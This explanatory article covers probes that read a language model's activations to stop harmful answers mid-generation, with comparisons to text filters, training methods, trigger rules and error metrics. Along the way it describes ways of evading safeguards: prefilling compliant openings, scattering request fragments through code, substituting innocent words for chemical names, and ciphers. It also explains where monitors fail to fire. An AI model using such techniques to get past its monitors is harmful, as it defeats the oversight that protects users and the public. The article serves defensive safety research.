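# Stopping a language model's answer on a signal from its internal state: early detection, false alarms and the comparison with output filters

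## What does it mean to stop an answer on a signal from inside the model?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal (jailbreaks), so the companies that run the models add further checks. Many of these checks examine the text of the request, the answer, or both. Another kind uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while it produces the answer. The check cuts the answer short when those numbers resemble those that tend to accompany harmful content.

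### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds, and the system running the model can stop the answer between any two of them.

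Each round passes through a stack of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers for each token and turns it into a new list, drawing on the earlier tokens. These lists are called the activations, or hidden state. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an example model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, or about 188,000 numbers per token. No single number has an obvious meaning, but together they carry a good deal of information about the text, and fairly simple arithmetic can often extract it.

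A linear probe is about as simple as that arithmetic gets. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts z into a score between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, the weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −1.2, and the constant was −0.2. A token with activations 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 gets z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. If the next token has activations 3.5, 1.0 and −0.5, z is 3.5 and the score is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor fires on the second token but not the first.

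The weights come from labelled examples. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method at OpenAI, which is to collect one layer's activations on texts that people have labelled and fit a logistic regression, the standard way to find such weights. Working monitors usually add something, such as several layers or an average over neighbouring tokens. Tillman and Mossing call the probe "free" at run time because the model has to compute its activations anyway, and this is nearly true. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

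A probe needs labelled data, possibly a lot of it, because people can't tell in advance what a model's activations mean. Only someone with access to those activations can use it, and each new model needs a new probe.

In a halt, the system ends generation when the monitor fires and usually replaces the rest of the answer with a refusal message. Response-time monitoring means reading the model's state throughout the answer, rather than only once after the prompt.

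Timing matters a great deal against prefilling, an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues from them. A model rarely refuses after a compliant opening. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), prefilling raised the share of harmful requests answered by Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 57.8% to 95.0%.

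### Llama Guard, a filter that reads text

The usual alternative to a probe is an output filter, a separate classifier that reads the text of an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. The best-known family of output filters is Meta's Llama Guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned (trained further) on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's own testers had labelled. The rest were kept for evaluation. The filter receives a list of hazards with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the hazards concerned. Because the verdict is a single token, an operator can use that token's probability as a score and set a threshold on it, as with a probe. The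 operator can also change the list of hazards without retraining the filter. The fourth version has 12 billion parameters, covers 14 hazards and handles images as well as text, according to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Newer filters score higher on text benchmarks, according to figures from the French company Mistral reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

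### Four points at which a check can act

What a check reads and when it acts are separate choices, so a probe does not necessarily act earlier than a text filter. A probe can run on the prompt alone, and a text filter can run while the model is still writing its answer, in which case it is called a streaming filter. Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's language models, advertises its streaming filter Qwen3Guard as "Real-time Safety for Your Token Stream".

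The earliest time to check for a problem is when the prompt arrives, before the user has seen any of the answer. Meta considers catching problems this early an advantage. But the check can judge only the request, and if it blocks a dubious question, the model never gets the chance to answer it in a harmless way. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering answers did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Users can also hide a harmful request. Testers who attacked an earlier Anthropic system scattered the parts of a harmful question through a block of code and told the model to put them together, and the prompt filter let it through.

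Just before the first token, the model has run the whole prompt through its layers, but the user has seen no output. A text filter has no new text to check at this point, but a probe can read the activations at the end of the prompt, which reflect whatever the model has computed about the request. Whether the signal has appeared by then seems to vary. Zou and colleagues altered models so that their activations veer off course on harmful content. When they prefilled a harmful opening, the activations veered off within the prefilled words, before the model had generated anything. With another prompt, this happened only after generation had begun.

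A check that runs during the answer can use the prompt, the answer so far and the activations for every token of both. This helps detect hidden requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that questions split into scattered fragments often became detectable once the model started to respond, because it had to reassemble the fragments. If the service streams its answers, showing each token as it comes, the user has already seen everything before the halt, so the halt withholds only the rest. Checking tokens in batches, as Anthropic's text classifiers do, can let a little more through unless the service holds back each batch until it has been checked. How much this matters depends on where the dangerous part is. A long set of instructions loses most of its value if it stops at the second step, but halting the answer can't protect a one-line secret once the user has seen that line.

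A check on the finished answer can use the most text, but the service must either make the user wait for the complete answer or stream it and check it after the user has already read it.

Even a complete answer can mislead a filter that doesn't also read the prompt. Some of Anthropic's testers had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore moved to classifiers that judge the answer together with the prompt, which they call exchange classifiers. Disguises of this sort do make the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% in normal use, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and garbled the answer. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could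 find a third that reduces accuracy less.

### Counting the errors

Any such monitor makes mistakes in two directions, and the literature uses several measures for them that are easy to mix up. Take an invented test with 100 harmful and 900 harmless exchanges:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

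- The detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful: 80 of 98, or about 82%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 98 of 1,000, or 9.8%.

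Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the traffic. Suppose the same monitor, which catches 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 2% of harmless ones, runs on 100,000 exchanges of which only 100 are harmful. It catches 80 of those but also flags 1,998 harmless exchanges, so precision drops to under 4%. A precision figure from a test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore nearly useless for predicting precision on a public chatbot, where presumably almost everyone is asking about something ordinary.

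The flag rate is the easiest number to collect on live traffic because nobody has to label anything. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system. When harm is rare, most flags could well be mistakes, so a low flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. But the flag rate alone doesn't measure detection, since a monitor that never fires has a flag rate of zero.

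All four measures depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but also catches fewer harmful examples. Researchers who want a single number that does not depend on the threshold often report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

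A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that 45 of 900 harmless exchanges score above every harmful one, and the other 855 score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 855/900, or 0.95. But no threshold catches any harmful exchange without also flagging those 45, which are 5% of the harmless traffic, so an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% catches nothing. Real score distributions are less extreme, but a deployed system has to operate at very low false-alarm rates, and the AUROC gives that region little weight. It is more informative to compare detectors at a matched false-positive rate, with thresholds set so that each flags the same share of harmless items, and see which catches more of the harmful ones.

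### From diagnostic tool to off switch

Probes were first used to study neural networks. Tillman and Mossing trace linear probes to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained simple classifiers on a network's intermediate layers to understand what those layers contained. Other researchers later used probes to look for sentiment in language models' activations, or for signs that a statement was false. These studies used probes to learn about the model, not to intervene in its behavior.

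Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and others set out in 2023, combines reading a model's activations with changing them. In Tillman and Mossing's reconstruction of the reading method, researchers prompt the model about a concept, collect the activations at the last token for many examples, take the differences between pairs of examples and find the direction along which those differences vary most. This step needs no labels. The position of a new text along that direction then indicates how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also add or subtract a direction associated with refusal to make a model more or less likely to refuse.

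The circuit-breakers paper of 2024 came out of this programme and contains an early, well-documented test of a probe that ends the answer. The paper's main proposal was representation rerouting, which retrains the model so that its activations on harmful content point in a direction unrelated to the original one, after which the model can no longer produce the content coherently. Zou and colleagues added the probe for comparison, to see whether detecting the harmful state would work as well as altering it.

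They trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network with two hidden layers, on the same data as the main method, using activations from every token of the responses. If any generated token scored above a threshold, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes produced about as many false positives as the rerouted model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

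Across five settings, from plain harmful requests to attacks that optimise the model's numerical input, the unprotected Mistral model complied 80.6% of the time on average. The linear probe reduced this to 19.0%, the neural-network probe to 14.3% and rerouting to 11.2%. Unprotected Llama-3-8B complied far less often, averaging 32.6%, and the same three defences reduced this to 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1% respectively. Rerouting had the lowest average compliance with both models, although on Mistral the neural-network probe did better in two of the five settings.

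That is a strong result for a first attempt by people whose main interest lay elsewhere, but two features of the set-up favoured the probes. Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers did not know a probe was there and did not try to fool it. The threshold was also loose. On Llama-3, the protected system refused 6.2% of the WildChat conversations, against 2.2% for the model with no added defence. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate to 0.1% on the same collection, and we cannot tell from the 2024 results how many attacks the probes would still have caught at a setting that strict.

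*Activation Monitoring*, a paper presented at NeurIPS in 2024, reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers as monitors, and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both. From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic tested a system that combined them on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scored every exchange as the model generated it. When the score crossed a threshold, the exchange went to a larger text classifier. The system then based its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores, so the probe could not halt an answer on its own.

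## How is the monitor built, and what makes it fire?

To build a monitor, developers collect labelled exchanges, run the model over them to obtain its activations, choose which activations to read, train a small classifier, and write a rule that turns the classifier's stream of scores into a decision to stop. The classifier is simple. Most of the difficulty comes from the labels, which describe whole exchanges, while the monitor has to judge unfinished answers.

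### Labels for whole exchanges

A person or a large model can judge fairly easily whether a finished exchange is harmful. Marking the token where the harm begins is slower and more open to dispute, so training sets usually have one label per exchange. Cunningham and colleagues trained on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and used a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to score each exchange as a whole. Yes-or-no labels worked about as well as these scores. Training on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

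*Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) also uses machine-generated labels. Its in-house Chinese dataset, Zhuyi, has about 600,000 training exchanges in 49 categories, labelled by Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of Alibaba's output filters. Labelling this way is cheap, but the probe learns the filter's mistakes along with its good judgements. Scores on this dataset measure agreement with the filter, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

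The harmless training examples need as much care as the harmful ones. If none of them are about chemistry, a probe for chemical weapons could do well in training just by recognising the subject. For such a probe, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, had a language model write the examples in pairs. Each pair had one request for prohibited information and one legitimate question on a related topic, based on the same combination of a rule about prohibited content, a persona (expert or amateur) and a situation such as role play.

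Two exchanges can have the same prompt and the same first 50 tokens of answer, all harmless, before one answer goes on to explain how to make a weapon and the other doesn't. The simplest training method copies each exchange's label onto every token, so identical activations are labeled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. No probe can fit both labels, so a monitor trained this way minimizes its average error by predicting 0.5 for these tokens, even though they are harmless.

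Training only on finished answers avoids the contradiction, but the monitor then runs on unfinished text, which its training data didn't include. *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper on stopping harmful outputs early, attributes existing filters' weaker performance on partial answers to this gap.

According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a streaming text filter, nearly every harmful answer in the usual training sets is harmful from its first token. A filter can therefore score well by judging the prompt alone, without reading the answer. The same is presumably true of probes, since the activations during the answer also reflect the prompt. A monitor that relies on the prompt would pass a test made from the same kind of data but miss an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

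### Which activations to read

Shu and colleagues trained separate probes on different layers of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 rose sharply between layers 18 and 21, reached 0.941 at layer 21 and then levelled off. The exact layer seems to matter less with more training data. When they trained a revised probe on the full dataset at each layer from 18 to 24, all seven scored above 0.97, although these scores come from a different part of the data.

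Cunningham and colleagues used a probe that reads every layer at once. They tested it and versions that read fewer layers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information, with each threshold set so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat. The all-layer probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, and every version with fewer layers did worse. Running a probe takes little compute, so there is little reason to read fewer layers when the serving software can supply them all.

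A probe can also read any of three sets of numbers in a layer. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the numbers for each token separately. The model adds both outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which it passes to the next layer. Earlier probes mostly read the residual stream. He et al. compared all three on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, in versions with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They scored them by log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and puts those rates on a logarithmic scale, so low rates count for more.

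On chemical weapons, MLP outputs beat the residual stream on all three models, by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 points. On biological weapons the differences were smaller. Attention outputs did best on Llama and Gemma, ahead of the residual stream by 1.5 and 2.4 points, while on Qwen3 the MLP outputs led by 3.6. These results are a little odd, because the residual stream contains both outputs. Perhaps a linear probe can use them more easily before the model adds them together. The best choice changed with the model and the topic, so a developer would have to test it. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* leaves part of the choice to training, using probes that learn how to weigh different tokens and layers.

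A new model normally needs a new probe, but a fine-tuned version of the same model may not. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to read five ciphers. On enciphered requests, probes trained on the original model had AUROCs between 57% and 67% before the fine-tuning, not far above guessing, and between 96% and 99% afterwards, without being retrained. Probes can apparently keep working after some fine-tuning, but they can't detect a meaning that the model can't decode.

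### Linear probe or small neural network

The probe can be a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. At layer 21, Shu and colleagues got an F1 of 0.892 from a linear probe and 0.941 from an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, with the same amount of training. Both figures again measure agreement with Qwen3Guard. The gap was wider on disguised text, such as Chinese text with words replaced by others that sound alike. The MLP also did better when the probes ran during generation, scoring 0.899 against the linear probe's 0.823.

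Anthropic's good results with a linear probe don't contradict this. That probe read all the layers, so it had far more input values, and it covered one fairly narrow subject instead of 49 categories.

Shu and colleagues then let a language-model agent try out design changes overnight. It ran 177 trials and kept 11 changes, which raised F1 from 0.926 to 0.950. Much of the gain came from mixing the two kinds of probe, with 80% of the score from the MLP and 20% from a linear part. Training on the 16 highest-scoring tokens of each exchange also helped. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the agent tested all 177 trials on the same 2,000 exchanges and kept whatever improved the result. The tests during live generation used the earlier, hand-designed MLP.

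### A training loss for unfinished answers

Cunningham and colleagues deal with the labelling problem by changing how they train the probe. They keep the exchange-level labels but smooth the scores and give some tokens more weight than others.

Let z_t be the probe's score at token t before the sigmoid function, known as the logit. The smoothed score is the mean of the last M logits:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

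The monitor smooths the logits over M = 16 tokens, so if one token's logit jumps by 16 and its neighbours' logits don't change, the smoothed score rises by only 1.

The second change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The standard choice is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The modified version is a weighted sum over token positions:

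L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and the sums start at token M, where the first full window ends. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A low τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, while a very high τ weights all positions about equally. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

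Take an invented exchange with just four smoothed scores: −3, −2, 0 and 4. The weights come out at 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.8% and 97.9%. Here is the loss for each possible label, next to the loss with equal weights:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.47 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | 1.22 | 3.95 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start now add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even though the whole exchange is labelled harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the one confident score of 4 adds a lot to the loss. This heavy penalty suits a monitor whose single flag can cut off everything that follows. Weighting scores by size regardless of sign would not work, because it would penalise confident "harmless" scores given before any harm had appeared.

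The probe with neither smoothing nor the weighted loss let the most attacks through. Each helped alone, and using both worked best. Smoothing over about 16 tokens worked better than using shorter or much longer windows. Cunningham and colleagues also tried using the highest score so far, or running maximum, as the prediction at each token. This resembles real use, because a monitor can't undo a halt. But training then adjusts the probe through only one token at a time, which can make it hard to optimise. The weighted loss outperformed both this method and a variant that introduced the running maximum gradually.

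These tests mostly measure whether the probe fires rather than when. An attack counted as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point during the answer, even if harmful text had already come out. The loss also doesn't depend on where in a harmful exchange the high score appears, so a probe could still achieve a low loss by using the shortcut in the training data and learning to score the prompt.

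In use, the system replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number:

ẑ_t = γ · z_t + (1 − γ) · ẑ_{t−1}

He and colleagues apply the same kind of average to their probe's scores. They tried values of γ from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1, which gives the slowest average, detected best. But a slow average takes time to react. If the score jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there, an average with γ = 0.1 takes seven tokens to pass a threshold of 2.

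Other researchers work on the labels more directly. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) uses a second model, the teacher, to find where unsafe content begins in answers already labelled unsafe. If the teacher can't find a starting point, only the last token keeps the unsafe label and all earlier tokens count as safe. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a text filter trained on conversations cut off after each sentence, with a separate annotation for every cut. Such labels give the monitor much more information about timing, provided that the annotations are right.

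*TRACE* (2026) keeps one label per answer but has the detector assign each token a hazard q between 0 and 1. It combines the hazards into a running risk:

R_t = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

Because this risk can only rise, small errors add up over a long answer. With a hazard of 0.001 at every token, the risk passes 0.5 at token 693. Crossing the threshold also doesn't show where the harm began, because the training data didn't include that information.

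### Making the probe less sensitive to single words

The weighted loss still gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows, so the name of a pathogen can dominate the result even when the conversation around it is innocent. This is the weakness that He and colleagues set out to fix. In one of their examples, a probe trained by Anthropic's earlier method flags a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" is a good name for a fictional disease.

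The SC-TopK method averages the eight highest window scores in an exchange and applies the loss to that average, so one high window should count for less than eight moderately high ones. But the eight windows need not be separate pieces of evidence. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a single extreme token appears in 16 consecutive windows and could account for all eight of the highest scores. The case for the method therefore depends more on its results than on the intuition behind averaging.

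A second term in the loss penalises uneven scores on harmless exchanges. It adds 0.01 times the variance of the window scores, with higher-scoring windows counting for more, so training flattens isolated peaks in harmless text. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their harm can come in separate bursts, such as a request and a later elaboration. Applying the penalty to both kinds of exchange gave worse results than applying it only to harmless ones.

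He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but don't say whether this means per cent or percentage points. It is probably percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report alongside it in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15 on the biological tests with Llama 3.1. Ordinary AUROC on those tests rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%. Most of the log-space gain came from averaging the top windows, which raised the score from 65.35 to 78.83, and the variance penalty added the rest.

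The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. For Qwen3, log-space AUROC rose from 86.66 to 94.07 on a set that mixed attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations. The average over both biological sets rose from 60.87 to 80.47, which implies an increase from about 35 to 67 on the other set, an in-house collection of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. So the method helped most where harmful and harmless text share a vocabulary, which is the case it was designed for. On chemical weapons, the ablation table shows gains of only 1.7 to 2.8 points, although the main text gives figures as high as 7.9. On general high-stakes conversations, the gains were about 1 point or less.

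Some harmless text still sets off the probe. Requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, triggered most of the probes He and colleagues tried, including their own. They also wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts around 64 alarming biological terms, in forms such as crossword clues and translation requests. All the probes did worse on these than on the usual biological tests, and so did a fine-tuned language model that read the text.

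### From a stream of scores to a stop

A trained probe produces only a series of scores. Shu and colleagues add two steps, one that combines recent scores and one that decides whether to fire.

The monitor can combine scores in seven ways: the latest score alone, an exponential moving average, a softmax-weighted average, the highest score in a recent window, the mean of the three highest, the 90th percentile, or log-sum-exp, which is a smooth approximation to the maximum. In tests on finished answers, taking the highest score agreed best with Qwen3Guard. The mean of the top three and the recent-window maximum were within 0.005 of it in F1 and were less sensitive to a single noisy token. The 90th percentile did badly on long answers, because the unsafe part can be so short that the 90th-percentile score comes from the safe part. The probes for Google's Gemini instead use the highest of several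 attention-weighted window averages.

The second step applies one of five trigger rules:

- Single crossing: fire as soon as the score reaches the threshold.
- Cumulative crossings: fire after K crossings in total, however far apart they are.
- Consecutive crossings: fire only after K crossings in a row.
- Leaky counter: add to a counter at each crossing and let it drain at other times, so that old crossings gradually stop counting.
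- Budget: add up the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold, and fire when the total reaches a limit.

An operator can also set a higher threshold for a warm-up period at the start of the output. Shu and colleagues include this for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The beginning of the chain of thought can cause false alarms, perhaps because the model often restates a dangerous request before refusing it.

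In an invented example with ten tokens and a threshold of 2, the logits spike once at token 3 and rise again from token 7. The consecutive rule fires when three logits in a row cross the threshold. The leaky counter gains 1 at each token whose logit crosses the threshold, loses 0.5 at each token whose logit doesn't, never goes below zero, and fires when it reaches 2.

| Token | Score | Single crossing | Crossings in a row | Leaky counter |
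|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | **stop** | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.5 | | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.0 | | 2 | 2, **stop** |
| 9 | 1.2 | | 0 | |
| 10 | 3.5 | | 1 | |

The single-crossing rule stops the answer at token 3, the leaky counter stops it at token 8, and the consecutive rule lets all ten tokens through. If token 3 is just an alarming word and the harm starts at token 7, the leaky counter gives the best result. The single-crossing rule fires on a harmless word, and the consecutive rule misses the harm because of one low score at token 9. If the whole passage is harmless, only the consecutive rule is correct, since the other two stop an answer that should have continued.

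The settings matter as much as the type of rule. On the same scores, a budget of 3 would run out at the spike, while a budget of 4 would last until token 8. A four-token average with a single-crossing trigger would fire at token 10. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a streaming text filter that also uses a "debounced" trigger. In electronics, debouncing means ignoring brief flickers in a signal.

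To choose their settings, Shu and colleagues ran the probe once on each benchmark, saved the score of every token, and replayed the scores through about 20,000 combinations of settings. The replay takes less than a minute because the language model doesn't have to run again. They kept the combination with the highest F1 for each benchmark, so their published figures are close to a best case. They advise recalibrating for every new task.

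The suggested default takes the highest score in a window of 10 and fires after 20 cumulative crossings of a logit of 2 (a probability of 0.88). It has no warm-up. The 20-crossing threshold is less strict than it sounds because the window maximum repeats each spike. If the window covers ten readings, one isolated spike produces ten crossings, and a second isolated spike anywhere later in the answer brings the count to 20 and stops the answer. The count also never resets, so long answers have more chances to trigger the monitor by accident.

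### How often to check

The monitor can also skip tokens. Shu and colleagues tested intervals from every token to every hundredth token on three benchmarks: Zhuyi, BeaverTails (in English) and CSSBench (adversarial Chinese prompts). Checking every second token changed F1 by less than one point on each benchmark and roughly halved the false positives on Zhuyi and BeaverTails. This interval is a reasonable default, although they searched for the best settings again at each interval, and differences of under a point may well be noise.

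Longer intervals between checks made the monitor clearly worse. When it checked every fifth token instead of every second, F1 fell by 3.6, 6.4 and 1.8 points on the three benchmarks. When it checked every hundredth token, it was still usually right when it fired, with precision of at least 0.70, but it missed most of the unsafe answers, with recall down to between 0.19 and 0.27.

These losses started at an interval of 5 tokens, and the length of the unsafe passages, which Shu and colleagues estimate at 10 to 100 tokens, seems to explain them best. A ten-token passage gets two readings at an interval of 5 and only one at an interval of 10, so a rule that needs several crossings can easily miss it. Shu and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the density of risky tokens, ρ, and expect trouble once the interval exceeds 1/ρ. But they put ρ at about 0.01, which would allow an interval of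 100.

A probe check took at most 0.6 milliseconds in their system, so skipping tokens saves little time. Skipping saves more with a separate text filter, because each check means running another model. *SentGuard* runs its filter at the end of each sentence, which requires fewer calls than checking every token and means the filter evaluates complete statements.

### What happens when the monitor fires

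The simplest way to act on the signal is to stop generating. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a list of suggestions for ridiculing someone, in reassuring language. The risk score first passes 0.5 at token 105 of a 236-token answer. The system withholds that token and everything after it, including six more suggestions, but the user has already received the first four. Token 105 is just formatting. The score had built up over the earlier suggestions, so the stopping point doesn't mark where the harm began.

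Developers can also have an alarm trigger a less final action than ending the answer, such as the second check in Anthropic's system. They can then set a lower threshold for the probe.

Shu and colleagues have built a prototype meant to change the answer rather than stop it. The weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score. When the monitor fires, the system subtracts a small multiple of that direction from the model's activations and lets generation continue. In preliminary trials, the model seemed to continue more safely instead of breaking off with a refusal. The researchers have not yet measured how often that happens, or how often the model returns to the harmful answer.

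## Are the first few generated tokens enough to decide?

The sooner a monitor fires, the less of a harmful answer gets out, so ideally it would decide within the first few tokens. Research on safety training gives some reason to think this is possible. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. A safety-trained model tends to open its reply to a dangerous request with words such as "I cannot", which make the rest of the refusal likely. If the answer starts with "Sure, here is" instead, the training has much less effect on what comes next.

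This is why prefilling works so well. The attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer, where the model would have refused, and the model continues from a point where its safety training is weak. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, can do this, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found these models systematically vulnerable to it.

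If a handful of tokens largely settle whether the model refuses or complies, the activations at those tokens should show which it is doing before any dangerous details appear, so a monitor could be placed there. But complying isn't always harmful. Models comply with most requests, and "Sure, here is" can introduce a soup recipe or instructions for a bomb. A monitor that decides this early has to recognise from those few tokens both that the model is complying and that the request was dangerous.

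### The five-token probe and its withdrawal

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) proposes a monitor of this kind and calls the method response-time probing. The model generates five tokens after the prompt and any supplied opening. The system averages their activations in each layer, and a logistic regression turns the average from one chosen layer into a score. The system stops the answer if the score is above 0.5. Mitra trained a separate probe for each of seven open models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, and chose the layer by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts.

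Mitra claimed that none of 40 prefilling attacks succeeded on any of the seven models and that the probe stopped none of 50 harmless prompts. Mitra also claimed that Llama Guard 3, tested on two of the models, flagged none of the 40 prefilled answers from either one.

Mitra has since withdrawn these results, saying in a note of November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical findings unsupported. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the method. The abstract doesn't describe the errors but refers readers to a notice on the first page and a list of known issues in the code repository.

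Errors of this kind can easily change a paper's conclusion. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attackers' measured success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2% on the same 258 runs when the scorer was corrected to check what the agent had asked the tool to do, as well as which tool it had used.

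Mitra's claim about Llama Guard looked doubtful even before the withdrawal. The paper reports that the filter flagged none of 160 answers, although 70 to 100% of them contained harmful content. The answers came from two models, with 40 per model produced by prefilling and 40 by an automated jailbreak method called AutoDAN. But in another table in the same paper, AutoDAN succeeded against undefended Llama-3.1-8B in only one of 40 attempts. If that figure is right, nearly all of those 40 answers were harmless, and Llama Guard was correct not to flag them.

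### Harmless questions with the same opening

The paper's appendices contain a better test than the main one. Its results come from the same withdrawn experiments, so they can't establish anything about the probe, but the design is worth copying.

In the main test, every attack came with a supplied opening, while the harmless prompts apparently had none:

| | No supplied opening | Supplied opening |
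|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 50 prompts (claimed: none stopped) | not tested |
| Harmful request | not tested | 40 attacks (claimed: none succeeded) |

A detector that only recognised phrases like "Sure, here is" would score perfectly on this test. To find out whether a probe responds to harm, researchers need to test it on the harmless questions in the top-right cell, which have the same openings as the attacks.

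Mitra tested harmless questions with four groups of openings on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 40 questions for each group. Probes that read the first layer reportedly stopped between 67.5% and 100% of these questions, depending on the model and the group. Mitra also took ten attacks that the Mistral probe had missed and replaced the harmful request with a harmless one, keeping the opening. The probe then reportedly fired on nine of the ten. If these numbers are right, the probe was responding mostly to the opening words, which would not be surprising for the first layer, where activations still mainly reflect individual words.

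Such a probe would raise false alarms in practice, because developers also supply openings for ordinary reasons, such as making an answer start in a particular format. Mitra reached a similar conclusion about what the probe had learned, and narrowed the claim to detecting a known family of attack openings.

Choosing a deeper layer might not have solved the problem. On Llama, a probe at layer 15 had a perfect AUROC in cross-validation but, according to the withdrawn results, then fired on every harmless question with a supplied opening. Cross-validation only measures how well a probe separates examples like those in its training data. If supplied openings appear almost only in the harmful examples, a layer where the probe detects openings will score as well as one where it detects harm. One later training set in the paper had 600 harmful examples and 45 harmless ones, and only 15 of the harmless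 ones had a supplied opening.

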